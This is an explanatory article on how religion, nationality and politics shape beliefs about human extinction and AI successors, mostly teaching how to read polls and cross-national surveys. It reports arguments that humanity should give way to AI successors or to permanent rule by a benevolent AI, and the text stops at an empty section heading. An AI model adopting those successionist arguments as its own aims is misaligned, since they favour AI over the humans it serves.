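# How culture, religion and politics shape attitudes toward human extinction and AI successors

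## What is being compared, and between whom

Human extinction is a state in which no human being is alive or ever will be again. Stories about the end of the world are much older than this idea, and many of the religious ones describe a catastrophe after which people still exist. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) dates the secular version, in which the species ends, to the Enlightenment, when thinkers began to draw on the new sciences of the earth, population and probability. Psychologists came to the subject late. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, knew of no earlier study of how bad ordinary people think extinction would be.

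An AI successor is an artificial mind, or a population of them, that takes humanity's place after humans have died out or lost control of the future. Journalists have begun to call people who hope for this "AI successionists".

People often claim that East Asians welcome robots and Westerners fear them, that devout Christians look forward to the end of the world, and that women worry about AI more than men do. To judge any such claim, a reader has to know what the researchers asked and whom they asked.

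### Four separate questions

"Attitudes to extinction" can mean at least four things:

- Likelihood: how probable is it that humanity goes extinct?
- Badness: how bad would that be?
- Priority: how much should society do to prevent it?
- Succession: would AI successors make it acceptable?

Perceived likelihood is how likely a person thinks human extinction is, and a belief about this can be common in a group without being right. Researchers try to estimate the actual likelihood in a separate scientific literature, which the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) surveys. Perceived likelihood also depends on the time period, since someone who gives extinction a one in a hundred chance this century may still be certain that it will happen eventually.

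Most people judge extinction to be bad, but they may mean different things by it. Schubert and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Someone who thinks mainly of the victims will find the step from no deaths to 80% larger. Someone who thinks mainly of the lost future will find the step from 80% to 100% larger, because survivors could rebuild. Only the person thinking of the future finds extinction *uniquely* bad, and a poll that asks only whether extinction is bad would not distinguish between the two.

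The priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how likely and how bad they think it is, whether they think anyone can do anything about it, and what else the money could buy. Someone who considers extinction probable, terrible and unstoppable might sensibly spend nothing on it. Coleman and colleagues use expected value theory as a benchmark, but do not claim that ordinary people reason by it. That theory ranks actions by multiplying the chance of each outcome by its value and adding up the results. One chance in ten of saving 1,000 lives then counts as 100 lives, and beats the certain rescue of one person. If the stakes of extinction are large enough, even a small reduction in the risk could outrank every other cause. Oregon Research Institute's project description, *The End of the World*, treats risk perception, the need for action and policy preferences as separate things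 to measure, and allows that some people may be indifferent to extinction or even in favour of it.

Succession is the hardest to define, because the people who discuss it have different futures in mind. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* makes the most direct case for it. He assumes that humans will one day be able to build conscious minds free of human vices. Because land, energy and effort are finite, and such minds could use them to live much better lives than ours, he argues that the decent thing would be to let humanity give way. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation would be smaller than the one before, until the last died in the company of its artificial descendants.

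Others would accept AI successors only on certain conditions. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that the entrepreneur Dan Faggella wants a "worthy successor" whose moral value would follow from its superior capability. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the criteria are instead consciousness, distinct individuals, art and curiosity. *why i am not a successionist* makes a distinction that a poll could easily miss. It favors trying to build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly inevitable, but opposes choosing one over human descendants on the ground that it was better.

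Two related futures differ from replacement by separate AI successors. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many technologists reject such successors and want posthumans who are transformed or uploaded versions of themselves. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an employee of an AI company who thought permanent rule by a benevolent AI would be much better than everyone dying. Humans lose control in that scenario but stay alive, so someone could accept it and still reject Shiller's proposal.

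### Three people and their answers

Suppose Ruth is a premillennial Christian. She believes that Jesus will return after conditions on earth have worsened to a low point, and she thinks that point is near. She would tell a pollster that the world will end in her lifetime, but she would say no if asked whether a day will come when no human being ever lives again, because she expects the faithful to live on under Christ. She would call extinction in that strict sense a horror, but she would spend little on preventing it because she does not believe God will allow it. She finds the idea of a machine as humanity's heir close to blasphemy.

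Martin has no religion and puts the chance that climate change will wipe out humanity this century at 40%. He agrees with Ruth that extinction would be horrible but disagrees with her about nearly everything else. He thinks it is too late for prevention, so he would rather see public money spent on making the remaining decades bearable. It would not comfort him if a thinking machine survived on a dead planet. His neighbour also puts the chance at 40%, but believes the earth would be better off without us.

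Ines is enthusiastic about AI successors, roughly as Shiller is. She too thinks humans will probably disappear, though slowly and by choice. How bad she thinks extinction would be depends on how it happens. She would consider a slow handover to happy artificial minds a triumph, but an engineered plague next year the worst thing that could happen, because it would leave nobody to build the successors. So she may well put more money into preventing extinction this decade than Ruth or Martin would.

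A loosely worded poll would group together people with very different views. Ruth and Martin both say the world is ending, Martin and Ines both think extinction is likely, and Ruth and Ines both expect something better to follow the present order, though they agree on almost nothing else. Their labels don't determine how they act either. Another premillennialist might work hard against pandemics out of love for her neighbours, and another pessimist might campaign day and night.

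### Beliefs and groups

Ruth's case depends on an eschatological belief, a belief about how the world or history ends, who brings the end about and what follows. The psychologist Matthew Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, others the collapse of civilization or its transformation (sometimes into a utopia), and others the physical destruction of the planet. Only extinction and destruction of the planet clearly rule out survivors. According to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, the time of trials in the typical end-times story separates out the worthy, who usually survive.

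Billet and his co-authors Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan therefore treat these beliefs as having several dimensions in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive...* (2026). People differ over how soon the end will come, what will cause it, what part they themselves play in it and what comes afterwards. According to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, UBC's own account of the research, they also differ over whether to fear the end or welcome it.

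Religiosity is how strongly a person believes in, practises and identifies with a religion, whichever religion it is. A Quaker and a Southern Baptist can be equally devout and hold opposite views of the last days, so a study that compares frequent with infrequent worshippers cannot show that a particular doctrine shapes attitudes. If a study finds a difference between Muslims and Catholics, the cause may be how devout they are rather than what their religions teach.

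Political ideology is a person's place on a left-right or liberal-conservative scale. It differs from party membership because a party includes people of several ideologies. The word "conservative" also does not refer to the same opinions in every country. Nation, gender, age and education overlap with religion, politics and each other, so they are less simple than they look.

### Where the evidence lies

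Pollsters have asked far more about worry over AI than about any of the four questions. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, draw on a database of roughly 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Their review concentrates on the United States and the United Kingdom, and they call the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in the surveys. They also warn that what people think about AI, how they feel about it and how they act are different things.

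Worry about AI is at best indirect evidence on the four questions, because a translator who worries that AI will take her job may never have thought about extinction.

Of the four, likelihood has the most evidence across groups, if one counts studies of end-times belief, which need careful reading for the reasons Ruth illustrates. There is some evidence on priority, mostly on people's willingness to support action against particular dangers. There is little on badness, and very few of the studies compare countries or faiths. There is even less direct evidence on succession. Most of the material on it is argument by people who have already taken a side, which shows that a position has defenders but not how many, or in which groups.

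### Reading the numbers

Researchers draw or weight a representative sample to match a population, such as all adults in Japan. A convenience sample consists of whoever was available, often people who have signed up to a website that pays for answers. Convenience samples can work well for an experiment that gives two random halves different versions of a question, but they are much weaker evidence that one nation differs from another.

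A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that accounts for chance differences in who is sampled. If researchers repeated a survey many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true figure. Coleman and colleagues asked 568 Americans how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that society can meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction this century. The average answer was 4.92, with an interval from 4.79 to 5.05. Intervals are wider for small groups. If a random sample of 1,000 people includes 50 Muslims, and they split evenly on a question, the interval for that group extends about 14 percentage points either way. The interval accounts only for chance error, so a biased sample can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

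An effect size measures how large a difference is, regardless of how certain we are that it exists. One common measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. In the example above, the average is 0.92 points over the midpoint of the scale and the standard deviation is 1.60, so *d* is about 0.57. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a very large survey, a difference can be almost certainly real but too small to help predict an individual's views.

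"Controlling for" something means comparing people who are alike in that respect, usually with a statistical model, and researchers can do this only for things they measured. Suppose churchgoers worry less about AI than other people do, but are also older. Controlling for age means comparing churchgoers with non-churchgoers of the same age. If the gap disappears, churchgoing by itself probably had little to do with it.

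### The checks, in order

Dreksler and colleagues list question wording, question order, response bias and sample make-up among the things that can distort a survey. These problems need to be considered before arguing about what causes a difference between groups. For example, the claim that religious people care less about human extinction than secular people do could rest on a large gap produced by a badly translated question.

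1. Identify the question. "Care less" could refer to badness or priority, and a careless writer might even infer it from likelihood. The wording matters as much. In one of their surveys Coleman and colleagues spelled extinction out as "such that no human being will ever live anymore", which leaves no room for Ruth's kingdom of the faithful.
2. Compare the samples. Did the researchers find both groups in the same way and at about the same time, and does either group resemble the population in the claim? Believers who answer paid questionnaires online may differ from believers who do not.
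3. Find out whether the questions work alike in both groups. Researchers call this condition measurement invariance. It fails if a word carries another meaning for one group, and a response style, such as a habit of agreeing or of choosing the middle option, can also produce a gap where opinions do not differ.
4. Look at the confidence interval and the effect size together. The gap should be more than chance would readily produce, and big enough to matter for the use somebody wants to make of it.
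5. Control for the obvious rivals. For religion these include age, education and political ideology. If the claim is about a doctrine, overall religiosity belongs on the list as well.
6. Look for a second study with other people and other wording. One result may depend on a single panel, or on whatever was in the news that month.
7. Keep the conclusion to the question that the researchers asked. Suppose the gap is real, and secular people do give extinction a higher priority. It would still not follow that religious people find extinction less bad, or that either group would accept an AI successor.

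## Choosing questions and samples that allow comparison

American polls on AI and human extinction have produced figures from 4% to 73%. Most of this spread comes from what the pollsters asked and how they let people answer. Changing opinion can't be the main reason, because the figures ranged from 4% to just over 50% in the spring and summer of 2023 alone. Comparing a German figure from one kind of poll with a Japanese figure from another could produce an apparent national difference of almost any size.

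### One country, many answers

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked American adults how likely each of a list of predictions about AI was to come true, and 53% called "AI will destroy humanity" very or somewhat likely. Similarly, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47.9% of Americans agreed in 2023 that AI was likely to cause extinction. The think tank Rethink Priorities got far lower figures in spring 2023 by asking about extinction before a deadline. Two polls from 2026 are just as far apart. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% think extinction from AI is likely, while *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival.

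| Source | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | How likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | The same sample | The same, in the next 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
| Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | Agree or disagree: "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 47.9% agree |
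| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely "at some point in the future": "AI will destroy humanity" | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely (53% after rounding) |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

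The 2023 rows are too old to show current opinion. They date from the first year after ChatGPT's release, and by October 2025, 58% of the Yahoo/YouGov sample had used a chatbot. They are still useful for studying wording, because several pollsters ran surveys within a few months of each other. All six rows measure perceived likelihood or worry, not how bad people think extinction would be or whether they would accept an AI successor.

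The deadline makes a large difference. Rethink Priorities designed its survey partly to repeat a recent YouGov poll that had set no deadline. In that poll, 17% of respondents said extinction from AI was very likely and 27% said it was somewhat likely. The answer options also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" but did not count it in its headline figures, and some people who chose it might have answered "somewhat likely" in the YouGov poll.

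Like "the end of the world", "destroy humanity" is looser than "extinction", and some people may take it to mean that we lose what makes us human. Some respondents to the Yahoo/YouGov poll may not have taken it literally. Just before the list of predictions, the pollsters asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity, and only 47% said mostly negative. So at least 5% of the sample thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative. Or they may have been guessing, because the predictions lacked two options from the earlier question, "equally positive and negative" (chosen by 29%) and "not sure" (13%).

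"Concerned" is harder to interpret than "likely". Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. It therefore asked separately how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, and estimated that 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. In his title, Jain describes the 25% who expect extinction but leave AI out of their top two as people who "don't care". That is too strong, because a voter can care about AI without ranking it that high.

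Some questions attach a condition. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Someone confident that companies will use proper safeguards could agree and still feel safe.

Pollsters and journalists also choose which answers to combine when they report a result. The firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for POLITICO in September 2026. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* combines all three groups and reports that 63% see at least a moderate risk. A headline could just as accurately give 37%, by leaving out those who saw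 a moderate risk, or 17%, by counting only those who were nearly certain. The poll took place while the news was full of warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic, so the gap between it and Jain's early-summer poll may be partly due to a real change in opinion.

The answer options can favor one result. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans" in the summer of 2025. Respondents could say they were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned. Someone who was faintly worried had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all", and "somewhat" counts toward the 69%.

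Repeating a question word for word gives much more stable results. Anthis and colleagues reused YouGov's question about concern that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" and got 51.5%, where YouGov had got 46%. On a proposed six-month pause in some AI development, they got 69.1% support against YouGov's 69%, and 65.9% when they framed the question from the critics' side. These differences between pollsters are small next to the 30 or 40 points that separate some of the likelihood questions. YouGov has also repeated its own question about the end of the human race, and concern has risen since March 2025. That is much better evidence of a trend than a comparison of two rows of the table.

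A cleaner way to test wording is to give each version to a random half of one sample. Yahoo/YouGov did this in the same October 2025 survey when it asked about the demolition of the East Wing of the White House. Half the respondents also read a sentence in which President Trump praised the project. In both halves, 26% approved. Many Americans probably already had a firm view of Trump, but few have one about AI and extinction. Rethink Priorities warns that its own questions may have partly measured "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot when asked.

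### Asking without a list

All these questions prompt respondents to think about AI. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, avoided this by asking an open question in a survey for Rethink Priorities. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the "three things that you think would be most likely" to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They sorted the answers into categories with help from a language model, whose work they checked by hand. They estimate that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9% AI.

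In a 2023 YouGov poll, Britons chose up to three causes of human extinction from a list, and 17% picked AI. Fewer people named AI in Elsey and Moss's survey, which gave respondents three blanks to fill in instead of a list. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it listed, or may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly. The gap is more striking because most other causes came up more often without a list. Climate change, for instance, was chosen by 38% in the YouGov poll and named by 58% in Elsey and Moss's survey, probably because nearly everyone filled in all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents ticked about two boxes on average.

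An open question measures what comes to mind, so it can't show how likely people think extinction from AI is. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities asked people for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. Someone who answers 15% might well leave AI off a list of three likely causes.

Limiting people to one or three answers can also create a false difference between groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI more often than other British voters did. Elsey and Moss are cautious about this difference, because Reform voters also named climate change much less often and so had an answer left for something else. The same thing may have happened in Rethink Priorities' 2023 American survey, which asked for the single most likely cause of extinction. AI was the least chosen cause,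 at 4% overall, 6% among Republicans and 3% among Democrats. But Democrats chose climate change far more often, which left fewer of them to choose anything else. Asking each person to rate every cause separately would remove the problem.

### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, a response style called agreement bias. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two countries think AI will probably cause extinction, but only in the second country do a fifth of respondents agree with every statement. Measured agreement there will be 52%, because those respondents add 20 points to the 32 points from everyone else (40% of 80%). The 12-point gap between the countries could be mistaken for a difference in opinion.

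Researchers can detect this bias by also testing the opposite statement. If 60% of people in both countries think AI will probably *not* cause extinction, 68% of respondents in the second country will agree with that statement. Added to the 52% who agree with the original statement, that makes 120% instead of 100%, because 20% of respondents agree with both. A questionnaire that mixes statements with their opposites lets researchers measure the bias and remove it from their results. Asking people to choose between two opposed statements avoids it.

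In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of respondents thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% must therefore have called both likely. Those answers look inconsistent, although someone who gives each prediction about an even chance could reasonably call both "somewhat likely".

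The test works only if the statements really are opposites. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agree that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agree that it will have valuable ones. At least 21% agree with both, which is sensible. Similarly, in the sample where 47.9% thought AI likely to cause extinction, 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. These views are compatible because people may fail to control something even if they are able to.

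Some people avoid the ends of a scale. If answers to a seven-point question about how bad extinction would be average 6.4 in one country and 5.3 in another, the second country may simply have more of these people. Researchers should check its answers to some unrelated questions, such as ones about taxes or football, which would then also bunch around the middle. They can also compare rankings within each country. If people in both countries rate extinction as worse than a pandemic that kills half of humanity, differences in how they use the scale do not affect that result.

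The number of answer options also affects how many people choose the middle one. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 found that 46% of Americans expected equal good and harm from AI, and 9% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities offered more answer options three months later, and only 19% chose the neutral answer, while 48% leaned toward more good. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thinks may have made people imagine something hostile. Because the polls differed in both answer options and description, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the different results.

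Answer options near the top or bottom of a list can be chosen more often because of their position. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) gave half the sample the options in reverse order, so any such effect would largely cancel out in the combined results and would show as a difference between the two halves.

### Careless answers

Careless respondents distort survey results most when an opinion is rare, and acceptance of human extinction probably is. Suppose 5% of people truly accept some outcome, such as the replacement of humanity by AI, and 10% of respondents answer yes or no at random without reading the question. Careful respondents who say yes make up 4.5% of the sample (5% of 90%), and careless respondents who say yes make up another 5% (half of 10%). The survey shows 9.5% acceptance, nearly double the true figure, and more than half of the yes answers come from people who didn't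 read the question.

With a common opinion the same carelessness hardly matters. If the true figure is 60%, the survey shows 59%.

Two groups with identical opinions can produce very different survey results if one answers less carefully. Suppose true acceptance of AI successors is 5% in both groups, but 4% of respondents in the first group and 20% in the second answer carelessly. If careless respondents choose "yes" half the time, measured acceptance would be 6.8% in the first group and 14% in the second. A researcher might then conclude that young people, for example, are twice as willing to accept AI successors, when the young respondents only answered less carefully.

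Careless answers can also make unrelated opinions look connected. Suppose that 5% of people hold each of two unpopular views, and that holding one makes nobody more likely to hold the other. If 10% of respondents answer yes or no at random, each view appears to have 9.5% support. About 2.7% of respondents will say yes to both, because the careless ones do so a quarter of the time. If the answers were unrelated, only about 0.9% would. A study might therefore report that people who welcome extinction are unusually likely to believe some conspiracy theory.

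Careless respondents tend to finish implausibly fast, give the same answer all the way down a page, contradict themselves, or fail an attention check, which is an instruction such as "choose *disagree* for this item". Researchers handle them differently. Anthis and colleagues removed people who failed a check halfway through, and Elsey and Moss excluded anyone who typed nonsense into more than one of the three blanks. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a poll of 1,007 likely voters, instead used the attention checks in weighting the answers. Removing people makes the sample less representative of the population if those with little schooling, or those answering in a second language, fail more often. To compare two groups fairly, researchers need to use the same checks and treat careless respondents the same way in both.

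### Whether the questions measure the same thing

Translation can change a question even when each word looks right. Depending on the context, "extinction" can reasonably be translated into German as *Aussterben*, a dying out that may be slow and nobody's fault, or *Auslöschung*, obliteration. Ines, the enthusiast for a gentle handover to AI, would feel very differently about the two. In the answer options, "somewhat concerned" could become *etwas besorgt*, a little concerned, or *ziemlich besorgt*, fairly concerned. Many people would accept the first description of themselves and reject the second, so this choice alone could change the reported level of concern.

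Researchers often have a second translator translate the text back into the original language. This catches gross errors but may miss differences in tone, since the harsher German word *Auslöschung* could come back as "extinction". Giving bilingual people one version or the other at random is more informative. If the two groups answer differently, the translation is probably responsible. In a finished survey, a bad translation often shows up as a large difference between countries on one question when they agree on all the related ones.

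Researchers can test for measurement invariance statistically. Suppose they measure how bad people find extinction with four statements, each with answers from 1 to 7. The usual model treats each answer as the result of an underlying attitude:

*answer = baseline + (slope × attitude) + noise*

Each statement has its own slope, which is how much the answer rises as the attitude gets stronger, and its own baseline, which is the average answer at an attitude of zero. Researchers fit the model to both groups at once. They then force the groups to share more and more of it, and check whether the fit gets clearly worse. There are three main levels:

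- Configural invariance: the same statements belong together in both groups. If this fails, the statements don't measure one common attitude, and researchers shouldn't use them to compare the groups at all.
- Metric invariance: the slopes are also equal. If this fails, researchers cannot say, for example, that religiosity goes with the attitude more strongly in Poland than in Japan, because a step on the scale means different things in the two countries. They cannot compare averages either.
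- Scalar invariance: the baselines are equal too. If only this fails, researchers may still compare how the attitude relates to other things, but they may not say that Poles find extinction worse than Japanese people do.

Almost every claim that one nation cares more than another compares averages, so it needs scalar invariance. Suppose a translator softens one of the four statements, and people in that country answer it one point higher than people elsewhere with the same attitude. Their average over the four statements rises by 0.25. If the standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.25, which is small but large enough to report as a cultural difference. When only one or two statements work differently across groups, researchers can sometimes allow for the difference in those statements and base the comparison on the rest.

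Questions can pass the invariance test even when a habit, such as agreeing with everything, raises every answer by about the same amount. In the model, this is indistinguishable from a stronger attitude, which is another reason to include opposite statements. The test also needs several questions about the same thing. Each figure in the table above rests on a single question, so nobody could check that question for invariance if pollsters used it in ten countries.

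A question about AI successors would need particularly careful wording, because a small addition can change what people are judging. Anthis and colleagues found that 26.8% of Americans supported legal rights for robots and AIs in general, while 37.7% of a separate sample supported them for *sentient* ones, meaning those able to have good and bad experiences. If the usual word for "AI" suggests a being with feelings more strongly in one language than in another, two countries' answers could differ by that much even if their people held the same values.

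### Who answers, and how freely

Online panels are cheap and fast, and most of the polls above used one. They reach only people who have internet access, read comfortably and are willing to fill in questionnaires. This excludes few Americans, but in a poorer country the panel may consist largely of graduates in big cities.

Suppose that in each of two countries, a fifth of adults are graduates, and 60% of graduates and 30% of everyone else expect AI to cause extinction. The true figure is 36% in both countries. If graduates make up a fifth of the survey panel in the first country but three-fifths in the second, the raw results will be 36% and 48%.

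Comparing a sample with the census before weighting can show whether it is unrepresentative. Anthis and colleagues publish this comparison. In the sample that answered their extinction question, 22% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 21% of American adults. Very large weights are another sign of an unrepresentative sample. If rural people with little schooling are 30% of a population but 2% of a sample, each of those respondents has to count fifteen times, and a handful of odd answers can move the national figure. The age mix matters for the same reason.

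Weighting helps only if the people on the panel resemble those of the same age and education who are not on it. Rethink Priorities used a more complex method, multilevel regression and poststratification. They estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place, predicted the answer for each combination, and averaged the predictions, weighting each by how common that combination is among American adults. They still couldn't reach people who never go online, about 7% of American adults in 2021. Infrequent internet users in their sample tended to be more concerned about AI, so the offline group may be too.

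Leaving out offline adults can't change the US result much. Even if half of the missing 7% expected extinction within 50 years, the overall figure would rise only from 22% to 24%. In a country where 40% of adults were offline, the same assumption would raise it from 22% to 33%.

In some countries, people have reason to fear that the authorities might see their answers. If a government promotes AI as a national achievement, worrying about AI may feel disloyal in a way that worrying about asteroids does not. Signs of this caution are many refusals or "don't know" answers on the sensitive questions only, or near-unanimous support for the official line.

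A list experiment can estimate how many people hold a view they may not admit to. A random half of the sample sees three harmless statements, and the other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "AI may destroy humanity". People report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 1.9, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 12% say so when asked directly, many are hiding their view. The method needs large samples because the estimate is a difference between two averages, each with its own margin of error.

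Surveys can also ask people what they think others believe, which is safer to answer honestly. Rethink Priorities tried this in 2023. When asked directly, 9% of respondents thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely, but on average respondents guessed that 18% of Americans thought so, and the median guess was 13%. Some people may have been hiding their views, though Rethink Priorities notes that they may just as well have overestimated other people's fears. The method would be more useful for comparing countries. If the gap between guesses and direct answers were far larger in one country than another, the direct answers would be poor evidence of a difference in opinion.

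### Countries and individuals

Even a perfect survey in fifty countries may not reveal how individuals differ. Suppose 20% of people are religious in one country and 80% are in another, and that 30% of adults in the first country and 50% in the second give high priority to preventing extinction. These figures alone don't show that religious people give it higher priority than other people do.

The figures inside the countries could point the other way:

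| | Religious people | Everyone else | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country where 20% are religious | 22% | 32% | 30% |
| Country where 80% are religious | 48% | 58% | 50% |

In both countries, religious people are 10 points less likely to give extinction high priority. Some other factor, perhaps a recent severe epidemic, raises the figure for both believers and non-believers in the second country. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring differences between people from differences between places the ecological fallacy.

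Someone who knew only that believers were less concerned within each country could make the opposite mistake and predict that more religious countries would be less concerned. A scatter plot with one dot per country therefore can't show whether religion, education or politics shapes what a person thinks about extinction. To find that out, researchers need to compare individual answers from people in the same country.

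## Checking whether countries differ on how bad extinction would be

Very few researchers have asked people in more than one country how bad human extinction would be. In the most direct comparison, Coleman and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans in July 2022 and 143 Chinese people in February 2023. About seven in ten in each country said that extinction would be bad, but samples this small could easily miss a real difference of several percentage points. Most other multi-country studies ask instead how likely people think extinction is, or how much they care about future generations.

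### The United States and China

Coleman and colleagues asked both groups whether extinction would be good, bad or neither, and how likely it is. They also asked how likely it would have to be before reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction would be bad | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| Neither good nor bad | 24.9% | 21.0% |
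| Good | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| Likelihood of extinction: median estimate | 5% | 15% |
| Likelihood of extinction: mean estimate | 20.1% | 22.5% |
| Likelihood needed for top priority: median | 30% | 40% |
| People whose needed likelihood exceeded their own estimate | 71.4% | 64.3% |

The gap in "bad" is 1.3 points. The standard error of a difference between two percentages, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one pair of samples to the next, is

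*√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )*

Extinction was called bad by 68.6% of 185 Americans and 69.9% of 143 Chinese respondents, a difference of 1.3 points with a standard error of about 5.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so Chinese people could be roughly 9 points less likely than Americans to call extinction bad, or 11 points more likely. If the true gap were 10 points, a study of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting it. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 1,800 people in each country. The figures for "good" are even less certain, because only 12 Americans and 13 Chinese respondents gave that answer.

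The result counts against a claim that most people in one country are indifferent to extinction while most in the other dread it. It can't show that they find extinction equally bad, because respondents couldn't rate how bad it would be. Coleman and colleagues later asked 251 Americans to rate this from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.56, but they didn't ask a Chinese sample. They also asked only Americans for their reasons, so Chinese respondents may have had different reasons for the same answer. The Americans' most popular reasons were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die.

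The researchers had expected people in China to rate extinction as less likely than Americans did. China tends to be more collectivist, and people in collectivist societies are arguably less worried about technological risks and more optimistic about the quality of the future. Instead, the Chinese median was three times the American one. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10), which means that if the two populations gave the same range of estimates, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

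The medians also make the gap look bigger than it is. Coleman and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which in effect pairs every American with every Chinese respondent and counts who gave the higher estimate. Their published statistic implies that the Chinese respondent gave the higher estimate in about 55% of pairs, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. For the likelihood needed to make extinction the top priority, the figure is about 53% (*p* = 0.41). So the prediction failed, but there is only weak support for the opposite claim, that Chinese people think extinction more likely.

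Optimism about the future might also affect how bad people think extinction would be. Schubert and colleagues surveyed 183 Americans and found a fairly strong correlation between expecting a better future and considering extinction worse (*r* = 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match). If Chinese people are more optimistic than Americans, and the same link holds in China, they should consider extinction worse than Americans do. The 1.3-point gap is far too small to support this prediction, but the estimate is not certain enough to refute it.

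The two surveys were also imperfectly matched. The Americans came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research, and the Chinese respondents from Lucid, a platform that supplies survey respondents. Neither sample was representative. The Chinese respondents were younger (35 on average, compared with 39), and a smaller share were women (38%, compared with 47%). They also answered seven months later, shortly after China dropped its strict Covid controls and a huge wave of infections followed, which may have made a deadly pandemic easier to imagine.

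The researchers excluded 59 of 202 Chinese respondents (29%) for failing an attention check, but 13 of 198 Americans (7%). Excluding careless respondents makes sense, but here it removed so many people that the comparison partly depends on how they would have answered if they had paid attention. If half of those excluded in each country would have answered "bad", the Chinese figure would be 64% and the American figure 67%, which would reverse the gap.

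The difference in time wording matters less. Americans estimated likelihood over "the next 100 years" and Chinese respondents over "this century", which had about 78 years left. The shorter period should have lowered the Chinese estimates, so it can't explain why their median was higher. The effect would also be small, since a 5% chance over 100 years is about 3.9% over 78 years at a constant yearly risk.

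American samples differ from one another by similar amounts. In the March 2023 study by Coleman and colleagues, Americans with no training in expected value gave a median likelihood of 12%, compared with 5% in the American sample used for the comparison with China. In Coleman and colleagues' 2024 sample, 66% called extinction bad, compared with 78% in Schubert and colleagues' 2019 sample, probably in part because the 2019 question offered only "bad" and "not bad". Comparing the Chinese figure of 70% with that 78% would therefore show a cultural difference that may come mostly from a missing answer option.

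Oregon Research Institute plans nationally representative surveys on extinction in a project that runs until April 2028. Assuming the surveys are of the United States, they should help settle what Americans think, but a comparison with China would need a matching Chinese survey.

### Britain and the United States

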